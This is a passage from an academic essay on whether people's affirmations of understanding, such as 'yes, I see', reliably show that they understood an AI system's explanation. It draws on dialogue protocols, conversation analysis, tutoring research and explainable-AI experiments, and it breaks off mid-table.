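Later protocols for explanation have not restored Walton's test, and they differ in what replaces it. In *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue*, Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2024) worked out in full the kind of dialogue that McBurney and Parsons had earlier sketched for questioning an explanation. It runs like a debate, in which the explainer states an explanation and the explainee has to deny it or ask about it. She may not concede immediately, because then no dialogue would have been needed. They take turns until one has no moves left. The explainer wins if the explainee concedes and leaves, and the explainee wins if the explainer does. If either side rejects the other's last point before leaving, the dialogue ends in disagreement.

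Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws exactly when the explanation belongs to a set of arguments that do not conflict with each other and that answer every attack on them. This result is useful for judging whether an explanation can withstand objections. They also argue that every dialogue the explainer wins transfers understanding, but their proof of this is much weaker. They assume that the explainer and explainee agreed on the state of the world, the language and the logic before the first move. They infer that the two therefore share a common understanding of the topic and "the capability of transferring such understanding". Having that capability does not show that any understanding was transferred, and this step of the proof does not depend on anything the explainee says in the dialogue.

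An explainee may also run out of questions because she understands too little to ask more, even where someone who knew credit scoring well could question the bank for an hour. The applicant could ask what the 45% means, accept the reply, concede and leave, and the bank would have won. By the same proof, its explanation would count as exhaustive because it had answered everything she asked, though she had still heard nothing about older accounts. Castagna and colleagues list a type of dialogue in which a tutor asks questions she already knows the answers to, but note that their own dialogue does not include such questions. They leave studies with users to future work.

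The dialogue game in Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024), *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, ends with a decision about the system's output. In their example, a classifier identifies a beer as a Blanche. The user asks why and learns that its colour is pale and its bitterness low. She then asks what bitterness means and why the beer is not a porter. The answer about porter does not satisfy her, and after getting another one she says, "Ok, now I trust your prediction". The system thanks her for her trust.

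The game ends when the user accepts or rejects the prediction. This suits the game's purpose of helping her decide whether to trust the classifier, but her decision is a poor guide to what she has understood. A brewer might understand every reason and still reject the prediction because she has tasted the beer. The explanation stage is optional, so another user might accept the prediction without asking for any reasons.

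The game also keeps a "knowledge store", meant to hold what the user knows from the explanations she has asked for. The system adds each explanation as soon as it has delivered it, before the user has replied. In the beer example, the answer about porter stays in the store even though it didn't satisfy the user and she asked for a better one. Arioua and Croitoru at least waited for the explainee to say that she understood before they took an item off her list.

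Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, describe the protocol of Madumal and colleagues as using "double acknowledgement" to confirm understanding, in which the explainee acknowledges that she is satisfied and the explainer acknowledges this in return. This makes the protocol sound like more of a check than it is, because its rules require neither acknowledgement and the second adds little to the first. When the clerk answers "Good" to the applicant's "I see", he knows no more about her understanding than he did when she said it. To learn more, he would have to ask her something before replying.

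Their own game is for groups of experts, such as doctors trying to agree on a diagnosis, and it closes only when everyone consents. In their example, three doctors discuss a patient who is tired and gaining weight. One proposes to stop and another agrees, but the third refuses because nobody has responded to a suggestion to test the patient's level of a thyroid hormone. The discussion reopens, the others ask for the reason and respond to it, and all three agree to close.

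This lets the explainee keep the conversation open and point to exactly what remains unanswered, which she cannot do in the other protocols. A bank's system could offer its customers the same. But Shaheen and colleagues also assume that participants are assertive and will challenge whatever they doubt, so anything unchallenged when the dialogue closes counts as agreed. That may be reasonable among three specialists. But an applicant who did not know what the 45% referred to, and was too embarrassed to ask, would be recorded as agreeing to it without even saying "I see".

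## What people do when they say they understand

The argument for trusting an affirmation begins with premise A, that people affirm only when it seems to them that they understand. This premise fails when an applicant who is lost says "I see" to get off the phone. It can also fail when she isn't pretending to understand, but says "I see" only to show that she is still listening.

### What "yes, I see" can do

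Conversation analysts study recordings of talk to find out how people organise it turn by turn. *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction* (Mondada, 2011) reviews their findings on understanding. A listener who says "uh huh" during a long explanation passes up a chance to ask a question and lets the speaker go on. She shows that she knows the explanation isn't over, but not that she understands it. Even "I understand" can have another purpose, such as closing a task or leading into a complaint ("I understand, but I've banked here for twenty years").

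The applicant could be doing any of these things when she says "yes, I see":

| What she is doing | Could she do it without feeling that she understands? |
|---|---|
| Showing that she is listening | Yes, and she may do it halfway through the explanation |
| Acknowledging that she heard the figures | Yes, even if she has no idea what the 45% is a percentage of |
| Claiming to understand | Only if she is insincere |
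| Agreeing that the bank was right to refuse her | Yes, if she simply trusts the bank |
| Closing the topic | Yes, if she has given up or has something else to ask |
| Being polite | Yes |

An explainee who says she understands can be doing several things at once, and the affirmation code that Madumal and colleagues used for their transcripts does not separate them. Some designers do separate understanding from agreement. The system in *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (2025) watches for signs of surprise or irritation while it explains, clears up any problem, and only then checks whether the explainee agrees. The person in the Gothenburg chats who objected to an explanation and then wrote "but ok, I see" was probably dropping the subject.

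### Claims and demonstrations

Harvey Sacks, a founder of conversation analysis, distinguished between claiming to understand and demonstrating it. Mondada discusses his example of a man who asks a visitor where she is staying. She says Pacific Palisades. If he answers "oh, Pacific Palisades", he has only claimed to know where that is, since anyone can repeat a name. Answering "oh, at the west side of town" would demonstrate that he knows. If he had said "in the center of town", she would have known he was wrong and could have corrected him.

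So a demonstration is useful even when it is mistaken. The applicant might say "I see" whether she had understood the 45% as a limit or mistaken it for an interest rate. If she said "So I'd have to get my payments down to 1,200", the bank would know that she could apply the limit, and if she said "So I should look for a loan with a lower rate", it would know that she had made that mistake.

Sacks and his colleague Michael Moerman thought that ordinary conversation doesn't need quizzes, because people continually show what they have understood by what they say next. This is a good reason not to test people all the time, but it supports relying on their next remarks more than on their affirmations. If someone says "I see" and hangs up, the explainer has no next remark to rely on.

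Whether people claim or demonstrate understanding depends partly on what the explainer asks. Koole (2010) studied teachers explaining mathematics problems to individual students and found that some points in these conversations call for a claim and others for a demonstration. Teachers who asked "Do you understand?" usually got a claim. A student who answered with a worked example would be doing more than the teacher had asked.

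Ingram and Andrews, in *Claims and demonstrations of understanding in whole class interactions*, found a similar division in 39 mathematics lessons at English secondary schools, and looked at how teachers responded to students' replies. When students only claimed to understand, the lesson moved on. One teacher asked "does that make sense?", heard "yeah", and turned to another student. In just over 40% of such checks, the teacher didn't wait for an answer and carried on as if the class had said yes.

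When students demonstrated understanding, the teacher responded to what they had said. After one student correctly used the word "isosceles" to justify an angle, the teacher asked what he understood by it. He knew that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, but he also called two of its sides perpendicular, and the teacher asked what he meant by that. If the teacher had asked only whether he understood the word, he could have said yes and nobody would have noticed the confusion. Ingram and Andrews's evidence is about the effect of claiming to understand, which is mainly that the lesson continues. They don't try to establish which students really understood.

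An AI system that ends its explanation with "Does that make sense?" is asking the person to claim understanding, which puts pressure on them to say yes. The applicant said "I see" without being asked, so her response may be slightly better evidence that she understood.

### Enough for current purposes

The best defence of accepting an affirmation comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) describes telling somebody something as a process with two parts. The speaker presents a sentence, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence that she believes she understands it. They have succeeded when both believe that she has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes.

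Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The listener can keep paying attention, start on a relevant next turn, acknowledge what she heard with a nod or "I see", demonstrate what she took it to mean, or repeat it word for word. Sacks treated repetition as a mere claim, but the two views are compatible if they concern different things. Repeating a phone number proves that the listener heard it correctly, which is nearly all there is to understand about it, but repeating an explanation proves much less, for the reason Scriven gave.

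People don't always want the strongest evidence of understanding, because giving it takes effort. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people in a conversation try to minimize their combined effort. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, which makes sense because one wrong digit makes the number useless, but it would be absurd to repeat a piece of gossip word for word.

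Clark's account also answers the objection that understanding should be tested every time. The other person has to understand the evidence of understanding too. If the bank had to test the applicant's "I see", it would also have to check that she understood the test, and so on without end. Clark and Schaefer propose that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. In one of their recordings, a speaker gives a book number, the listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says thanks. Checking can often reasonably stop at "I see".

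So if the applicant only wanted to know whether the bank had refused her because of a typing error, her "I see" is enough and a quiz would waste her time. But this defence assumes premise A. In Clark and Schaefer's model, an acknowledgement counts as evidence because the listener gives it to show that she believes she understands, but the model doesn't show that people who say "I see" usually believe they understand. Grounding is also about what the speaker meant, and *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of AI assistants that ask clarifying questions, notes that grounding doesn't establish that what follows is right.

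How much evidence of understanding is needed therefore depends largely on what the explanation is for. Clark and Schaefer expect people to want more evidence when the message is complicated or the purpose is demanding. Neither is true when an app explains why it recommended a film. A hiring manager who will use a system's rankings for the next hundred applicants needs to understand more, and so does an applicant for credit who is choosing between paying down debt and waiting for her account to age. The person explaining and the person listening can also have different standards. Clark and Brennan describe a father teaching his five-year-old son to play a game or work a machine. The boy may think he has understood while his father still has doubts and keeps testing him.

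The father has a reason to keep going, because he cares whether his son learns. Similarly, Brennan points out in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that a man who hates being stood up in public will want strong evidence that his friend has understood their plans. He decides how much evidence to ask for, and he will be left waiting if it was too little. In the credit case, the bank decides whether to check, but it is the applicant who may pay off the wrong debt. We can't assume that the bank will ask for as much evidence as her purposes require.

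How often people acknowledge an answer also depends on the medium. Clark and Schaefer cite an analysis of recorded British conversations in which people acknowledged the answer to a question 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone. This is probably because people on the telephone sometimes spoke where they would otherwise have nodded, rather than because they understood more. In a typed chat with an AI system, "ok" may be the only sign that the explainee is still there. But typing it takes more effort than nodding, so people who do may mean more by it.

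### What "yes" was worth in tutoring

Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, compared students' affirmations of understanding with how well they did in a course. Three graduate students at Memphis State University tutored 27 undergraduates on difficult topics in research methods, such as graphs and factorial designs. In transcripts of 44 sessions, about 35% of the tutors' questions were general checks such as "Do you understand?" Students answered 57% of these checks with some form of yes and 7% with no, and gave no answer to the rest.

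The researchers then correlated what students said in the sessions with their exam scores and final grades. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| In the tutoring sessions | Exam score | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks the student answered with yes | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Share of checks the student answered with no | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Share of the student's answers to other questions that were complete | 0.32 | 0.43 |
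| Share of those answers that were wrong, vague or missing | −0.52 | −0.49 |
| Number of questions the student asked | −0.22 | −0.34 |

How often students said yes was almost unrelated to how well they did. Students who more often said *no* tended to have higher exam scores, perhaps because better students notice more of what they have missed. Students with As said yes to 46% of the checks of their understanding, those with Bs and Cs to about 61%, and the weakest students to 52%, but with so few students this pattern could be due to chance.

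The quality of students' answers was a much better guide to their understanding than their affirmations. Their questions were less useful than their answers. The number of questions a student asked was a poor guide, and students who asked more tended to get slightly lower grades. The share of a student's questions that asked "why", "how" or "what if" correlated with higher exam scores (0.44), but only 22% of students' questions were of this kind, so a tutor would have few to judge by.

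The figures for "yes" need several qualifications. Exam scores and grades reflect a whole course, and only 10% of the exam questions covered information from the tutoring sessions, so a student could truthfully say that she had understood an explanation of histograms and still fail a question about sampling. With 27 students, the estimate is also imprecise, and by the usual formula the true correlation between saying yes and exam scores could be as high as about 0.4. Answering a tutor's question is also a lot like answering an exam question, so we should expect good answers to predict exam results better than affirmations do. Still, a tutor would have learned very little about which students needed help by counting how often they said yes.

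We also can't tell from the study whether premise A was at fault. Person and colleagues offer two explanations for the high share of affirmations. Students may have said yes out of politeness, which would break premise A, or they may have sincerely thought they understood and sometimes been mistaken. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed a private record of how well each student felt she understood when she said yes.

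### Politeness towards a tutor

There is good reason to suspect that people who say they understand are being polite. A student who tells her tutor she doesn't understand an explanation implies that it was a bad one. She also reveals her own ignorance and asks for more of the tutor's time.

Person, Kreuz and colleagues (1995), in *Pragmatics and Pedagogy*, looked for such pressures in tutoring sessions on research methods and in algebra sessions where high school students tutored seventh graders. They used Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, in which people try to protect both their own self-image and the other person's. Tutors were polite too. One told a student that she had "the right numbers" on a graph and only hinted that she had forgotten to label the axes, so the student missed the hint and offered to draw a line instead.

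The paper's clearest example of an unreliable affirmation comes from algebra. A tutor asked a student twice whether he had any problem with a certain kind of word problem, and he said "not really" and then no. The tutor then gave him one about Dan, who earned $56, twice what Jim earned, and asked for the equation. The student replied, "Ah, I can't write the equations." He gave up so quickly that he may have known all along and given his first two answers to save face, but he may also have found out only when he saw the problem. The paper doesn't count its examples, so it can't show how often this happens.

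Person, Kreuz and colleagues recommend that tutors probe for gaps and tell students beforehand that they will do so, because a question the student expects is less threatening. A bank could likewise tell every customer that it will ask one question at the end to check whether its message was clear. A wrong answer would then reflect on the bank's wording at least as much as on the customer.

### Does the pressure persist with a machine?

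Some of these pressures should weaken when the explainer is an AI system, because it has no pride in its teaching to hurt and the applicant takes up nobody's time by asking again. She may still want to finish the conversation, and she may feel embarrassed even with nobody watching. If she thinks someone at the bank will read the chat, or that her replies could affect her next application, she has as much reason to hide her confusion as she would with a clerk.

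Writers on AI disagree about how socially people treat it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that users rarely flatter AI systems, because they gain nothing by it. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) points to earlier research in which people responded socially to computers despite knowing they were machines. Both could be right, since a person who never flatters a chatbot might still say "ok, thanks" out of habit.

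The nearest behavioural evidence comes from *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), in which Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to label the turns in three sets of conversations. People talked to language models in two of the sets and to a person playing the assistant in the third.

| Share of users' turns | With a language model | With a person playing the assistant |
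|---|---|---|
| Correcting a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Asking for or giving clarification | 6% | 3% |

The difference between the sets may not mean that people are much less shy with machines, because the language models may have misunderstood more often and the tasks differed. It is also easier to tell a chatbot that it has misunderstood you than to admit that you have misunderstood it. The figures for clarification are more relevant to premise A, because someone who asks "What did you mean by that?" is not pretending to understand. They suggest that people are at least willing to ask, but they leave out anyone who was confused and said "ok".

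A direct experiment would give people the same explanation in a chat and tell half of them it came from a person and half that it came from an AI system. Each time participants said they understood, they would privately record whether they had felt they did. If those who believed they were talking to an AI system were much less likely than the others to say they understood when they felt confused, premise A would hold more reliably for AI explainers than the tutoring studies suggest.

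A machine may also be worse than a tutor at noticing when people say they understand but don't mean it. *UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine "digital humans", animated characters that reply to people on video. On a scale from −3 to 3, all nine averaged below zero for how well they addressed needs that people had conveyed through their faces, gaze, head movements and gestures, although all nine scored above zero for the overall quality of their replies. The clips were not explanations, but a system with this weakness would probably accept a puzzled customer's "yes" as sincere.

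Some explaining systems draw further conclusions from such replies. The agent in *SNAPE-PM* (2025) adapts its explanations to its estimates of the listener's attentiveness and expertise, both of which depend on positive feedback. When one simulated listener, Luna, went back to giving more feedback, the agent's estimate of her expertise rose quickly. If a customer said "yes" to everything out of politeness, such an agent could mistake her for an expert and might then give her explanations that were even harder to follow.

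## How well the feeling of understanding tracks understanding

Suppose the applicant says "I see" because she feels that she understands, and not to be polite. If Premise B is true, she does understand. Most of the evidence against the premise comes from psychologists who asked people to rate their own understanding and then made them use it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The best-known demonstration that people overestimate their understanding is a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. They taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that the participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them. They also answered a question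 that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation of it. After each of these steps they rated their original knowledge again, according to Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*. The ratings fell each time, and people were often shocked by how little they had known.

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

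The illusion mainly affects knowledge of mechanisms. People are fairly good at judging how much they know about facts, such as capital cities, and procedures, such as cooking pasta. Keil suggested four reasons why knowledge of mechanisms is harder to judge, and all of them could affect the applicant.

| Why people misjudge mechanisms | How it could affect the applicant |
|---|---|
| They mistake what they can see in front of them for what they have in their heads | The message makes sense while it is on her screen, but she can't reconstruct it the next day |
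| They grasp how something works at one level and assume that they grasp the levels below | She knows that the model has a debt limit and assumes that she knows how it decides |
| They don't know what a complete explanation would look like | Nothing tells her whether the rule has further conditions |
| They rarely have to explain how things work | She has probably never explained a credit model to anyone |

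By contrast, someone who tries to name the capital of Peru finds out at once whether she can, and knows when she has finished.

The fall in ratings is hard to interpret because people may have understood the first question differently from the experimenters. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a person who gives herself a six for zippers may mean that she can use one. When she later lowers the rating, she may be answering a different question. The applicant's "I see" could be true if she means that she knows how to get accepted, but false if she means that she knows how the model works.

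The usual account of why explaining lowers people's ratings of their own understanding is that they run into particular gaps in their knowledge as they write. But Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three preregistered studies that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. They can't have found a gap in their knowledge of snow by thinking about zippers. Perhaps failing at one explanation makes people more modest in general, or changes how they interpret the rating scale. In either case, a lower rating doesn't show that the person has discovered what she was missing.

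Rozenblit and Keil's participants were also judging knowledge they had picked up over the years, whereas the applicant has just received an explanation. This may make her judgement less reliable. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people who watch online explainer videos are particularly prone to overestimate what they have understood. They grasp what they can observe of a phenomenon and assume that they also understand the mechanism underneath.

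### Looking for the illusion in explanations of AI

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who had received explanations of an AI model. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. A model made of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment from seven facts about the borrower and the loan. The explanations were feature attributions, shown as colours in a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. Red marked the facts that raised the predicted risk, and blue marked those that lowered it. Participants could also load new requests, and make up their own to see what the model predicted.

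Participants explored the spreadsheet for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and then saw how they had done. Six of the questions were forward simulation, and the other two asked which of three loan requests the model would rate as the most or the least risky. After each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online alone. The online group also gave a rating at the start, when they had seen only the model's predictions.

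| Average rating after | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel they understood the model better, but their average rating of their own understanding ended well below where it started. After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were justified, since the moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, when guessing would have produced 1.86.

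Trying to explain the model lowered ratings only in the moderated group. Those participants spent about eleven minutes writing, compared with under seven for the online group, and the moderator's presence may have made them take the task more seriously. But the groups were also recruited differently, one from a university mailing list and the other from a website for paid studies, so we can't be sure that the moderator made the difference. A bank's customer reading a message on her phone is still more like the online group.

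More surprisingly, making predictions didn't lower ratings in either group. The participants did badly on the test, but most didn't notice until they saw the right answers. That is some reason to doubt Buschmeier and colleagues' suspicion that people judge their abilities more accurately than their knowledge.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence against premise B. Every participant did all the tasks, so there was no comparison group that only rated its understanding several times. The final fall in ratings also came after participants had seen a low score, which would make most people rate themselves lower. An average of 4.75 is also a modest rating. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant understanding the effect of particular values and how they interact. Someone could deserve a 4 and still fail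 to predict whether a borrower's risk was between 41% and 60%.

The ratings were also about the model, whereas premise B is about the explanation. Chromik and colleagues concluded that participants understood the reasons for individual predictions but struggled to judge how typical those reasons were. For example, one participant who thought aloud decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Such a person is right that she understood what she was shown, but mistaken in thinking she understands the model. So the results count against inferring directly that someone understands the model because it seems to her that she does. That inference depends on C as well as B.

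The applicant makes the same mistake if she takes the debt limit for the whole rule. But an incomplete explanation doesn't have to produce an illusion of understanding. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists who treat them as provisional are aware of their limits. If the bank had added that other conditions can affect the result, the applicant would have known no more about account age, but she would have been less likely to think she had the whole rule.

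### How well readers judge what they have read

Research on reading comes closest to testing premise B, because participants judge how well they understood a text and then take a test on it. *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension* (Wiley, Griffin and Thiede, 2005) reviews this work. In a typical experiment, each participant reads several texts (15 in the original version), rates how well she understood each one, and takes a test on each. The researchers then calculate the correlation between her ratings and her scores, which is close to 1 if she gives her highest ratings to the texts she does best on.

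Across 25 studies from one laboratory, the average correlation between how well readers thought they understood texts and how well they did on them was only 0.27. When readers rated their understanding of one text above another, they did better on that text roughly six times in ten, compared with five in ten by guessing. People judge simpler learning much more accurately. In one study of memorised word pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.93.

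The correlation doesn't show whether a reader's ratings are too high or too low overall, which matters for an affirmation. Suppose a reader rates her understanding of three texts as 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, and scores 1, 2 and 3 out of 7 on the tests. Her correlation is a perfect 1 because she has put the texts in the right order, but she has overestimated her understanding of all three and might well say "I see" after each. Another reader could be right that she understood all three texts well enough and still put them in the wrong order. Premise B is about whether a person has understood *enough*, so a low correlation is a reason to doubt it but doesn't directly measure how often it fails.

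Researchers have tried several ways of making readers' judgements of their own understanding more accurate, with mixed results. When people memorise word pairs, waiting a while before judging helps a great deal, probably because they then have to rely on what they can still remember. With texts, waiting made judgements more accurate in one study but less accurate in another. Practice tests had modest effects at best. Instructions on how to read and questions placed alongside the text sometimes helped. Wiley and colleagues found these effects less striking than how often methods that worked in one study failed in the next.

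Wiley and colleagues suspect that poor tests partly explain the low correlations. Early studies often used a single paragraph and one question about its main idea, which participants could sometimes answer from general knowledge or a keyword. Other tests measured memory for facts stated in the text, while readers may have been judging whether they understood how the ideas fitted together. If someone understands how blood flows through the heart but forgets the name of a valve, a test of names will make her accurate judgement look wrong. Wiley and colleagues conclude that we can't confidently say whether readers are as bad at judging their own understanding as the correlations suggest.

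They recommend longer texts about causes, with questions about relations that the text implies but doesn't state. In a simple text, there is little to understand beyond what the words say, so remembering it and understanding it are almost the same. The bank's message is simple in this way. An applicant who knows what the 45% refers to has little left to misunderstand, and she is probably a better judge of her understanding than these studies suggest. We should trust her judgment less if the bank sends her two pages about how thirty features interact.

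### Whether the feeling deserves any trust

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about scientists, who also tend to accept explanations that feel right. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, whose warning Walton took up, argues that this feeling is a poor guide. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. People treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is good, and often stop looking for a better one when they have it.
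2. The feeling is a good reason to accept an explanation only if it tends to go with accurate explanations.
3. The feeling comes largely from overconfidence and hindsight, which can make a false explanation feel as satisfying as a true one.

Trout adds that the ancient physician Galen presumably felt he understood melancholy when he attributed it to black bile, and that alchemists must often have felt the same about their theories. He acknowledges that the feeling has also accompanied excellent explanations, such as Darwin's account of the origin of species, but concludes that it is a valid sign of genuine understanding only when the explanation is accurate. The applicant would therefore have to know that the bank's message was accurate before she could rely on her feeling that she understood it.

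The historical examples show less about premise B than they seem to. Galen's theory was false, but he certainly understood it. His mistake was thinking it was true of the body, which is a failure of premise C. A list of famous errors also doesn't show how often the feeling misleads people, since the list could be just as long if the feeling were usually right.

The claim about overconfidence bears on B, but Ylikoski finds Trout's support for it weak. Trout relies on a general human tendency towards overconfidence, which critics have challenged on theoretical and methodological grounds, and he cites no studies of how people judge explanations. Keil's experiments provide such evidence. They support a narrower claim about explanatory knowledge and don't depend on the assumptions that the critics attacked.

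Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is unreliable but gives it a limited role. He treats understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a thing can work out what would happen if it were different, and can show this by controlling, predicting or explaining it. The feeling is a separate mental experience, and people can have either one without the other. Citing the philosopher Stephen Grimm, Ylikoski calls the feeling a fallible indicator of the ability.

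Keil suggested that the feeling of understanding gives people the confidence to try things and signals when they know enough to stop looking. Understanding anything completely would take far too long, so people need some signal for when to stop, and an imperfect one is better than none. This is a good defence of the applicant's decision to stop asking questions about a small loan. But it doesn't show that the feeling is accurate often enough for the bank to rely on it, and the bank may have helped to produce it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that when a language model gives advice in a neat chain of reasons and a confident tone, users can easily feel that they understand their problem, and are then less likely to check elsewhere.

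In a 2004 reply to Trout, the philosopher Henk de Regt took him to be dismissing understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous, and defended a pragmatic account of it that focuses on scientists' skills and the intelligibility of their theories. In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout answered that de Regt had misread him, because he had distinguished genuine understanding from the counterfeit kind. They still disagree about whether understanding is objective or depends partly on context, but *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* notes that both identify it by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. So although de Regt defends the importance of understanding, neither he nor Trout would count the applicant as understanding the refusal merely because she felt that she did.

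### Affirming after an attempt

If people misjudge their understanding partly because they have never tried to use it, an affirmation should be better evidence of understanding after they have tried. The bank could ask the applicant to say in her own words why the model refused her, or to predict what it would do with lower payments, before asking whether the explanation makes sense. Ylikoski thinks making explanations more explicit might improve people's judgement by giving them more practice and a clearer idea of what a complete explanation looks like. But he is cautious, given how hard it has been to improve readers' judgements of their comprehension.

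Whether it works depends on *who* stops saying "I see". Suppose that 50 of a bank's 100 customers understand its message and 50 don't.

| When the bank asks | Affirm and understand | Affirm but don't understand | Share of affirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 48 | 40 | 55% |
| After an attempt that makes everyone equally cautious | 36 | 30 | 55% |
| After an attempt that mostly corrects those who were wrong | 45 | 15 | 75% |

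These figures are invented. In the second row, the attempt has made the customers more modest, but an affirmation is no better as evidence than before. The findings of Meyers et al. are a reason to worry about this, because people who lower all their ratings after one failed explanation may not be learning which things they don't understand.

Chromik and colleagues' results are more encouraging about attempts with feedback. How far ratings fell at the end depended on how many questions a person had got right, which is closer to the third row. On average, the moderated participants who got four out of eight didn't lower their ratings. The online participants lowered theirs even with five right, apparently because they had expected to do better. Making predictions without feedback had changed ratings very little. So if the bank asks the applicant to predict the model's output, it should also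 show her the actual output.

By then the bank has her prediction, which is usually better evidence of what she understood than anything she says about it. It is still useful to ask her whether the explanation makes sense, partly because her answer can reveal a problem with the explanation itself. If the bank asks her to predict the decision for the customer with the six-year-old account, she will predict a refusal and then see that the model accepts him. If she is honest, she will now say that the explanation doesn't make sense, and ask why his account matters.

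## Experiments that compare reported with tested understanding of AI

If the applicant says whether she understands and also predicts the model's decisions, the bank can compare what she says with how well she predicts. But one customer's answers can't show whether the bank should believe customers in general when they say they understand. In some explainable AI experiments, many people rate their own understanding and also take a test, so researchers can make the same comparison across a group.

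In 2019, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues measured the reported and tested understanding of 199 people who had used different explanations of a university admissions algorithm. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate a model's outputs.

### What the questionnaires ask

Experiments usually measure reported understanding with the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Robert Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. After using the system and receiving its explanations, people rate how far they agree that the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals, among other things.

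The wording of the one item about understanding varies. In Hoffman and colleagues' draft, the user agrees that she understands "this explanation" of how the tool works. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), the user agrees that the explanation has let her know how the machine learner works, and in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), that she understands "how the trained model works". The applicant in the credit case could truthfully agree with the draft item because she understood the bank's message, but she would be wrong to agree with either of the others because she had never heard of the exception for older accounts. The bank needs only premises A and B to trust her answer to the draft item, but it also needs C to trust her answer to either of the others.

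To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft items was essential for measuring satisfaction, and set aside one that many found confusing. Then eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations scored higher on average (42.75 against 30.00), but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but Baer and colleagues write that nobody has validated it psychometrically.

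Neither check compared people's ratings with what they had understood. Hoffman and colleagues only hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, and they recommend eliciting mental models separately, for example by asking users to predict what the system will do and to say how confident they are and why. The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), also lists satisfaction and mental models as separate things to assess.

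Most studies collect these ratings on a form afterwards, whereas the applicant says "I see" during a conversation. Someone who ticks "agree" on a form has no explainer waiting for a reply, so she has less reason to be polite and may have had longer to think. She may also have already taken a test. But she may agree with a statement merely because it is on the form. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how well people judge their own understanding than about how they use "I see".

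### When researchers control how correct an explanation is

Baer and colleagues made explanations less and less correct and measured how people's predictions and ratings changed. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. There was no real AI, and the researchers had made each curve by adding a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B to random ups and downs. The added peak or valley took up 15% of the curve's length, and the random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed help to see which one mattered.

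The help was a heatmap that highlighted part of the curve. It showed participants where to look, but not that a peak there meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. They had to work that out from feedback on 20 practice curves. They then made 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would score 0.50 on average.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of correctness. In one group, the heatmap was centred on the right part of the curve. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right part. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

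| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average test accuracy | Correlations between the five ratings and accuracy | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
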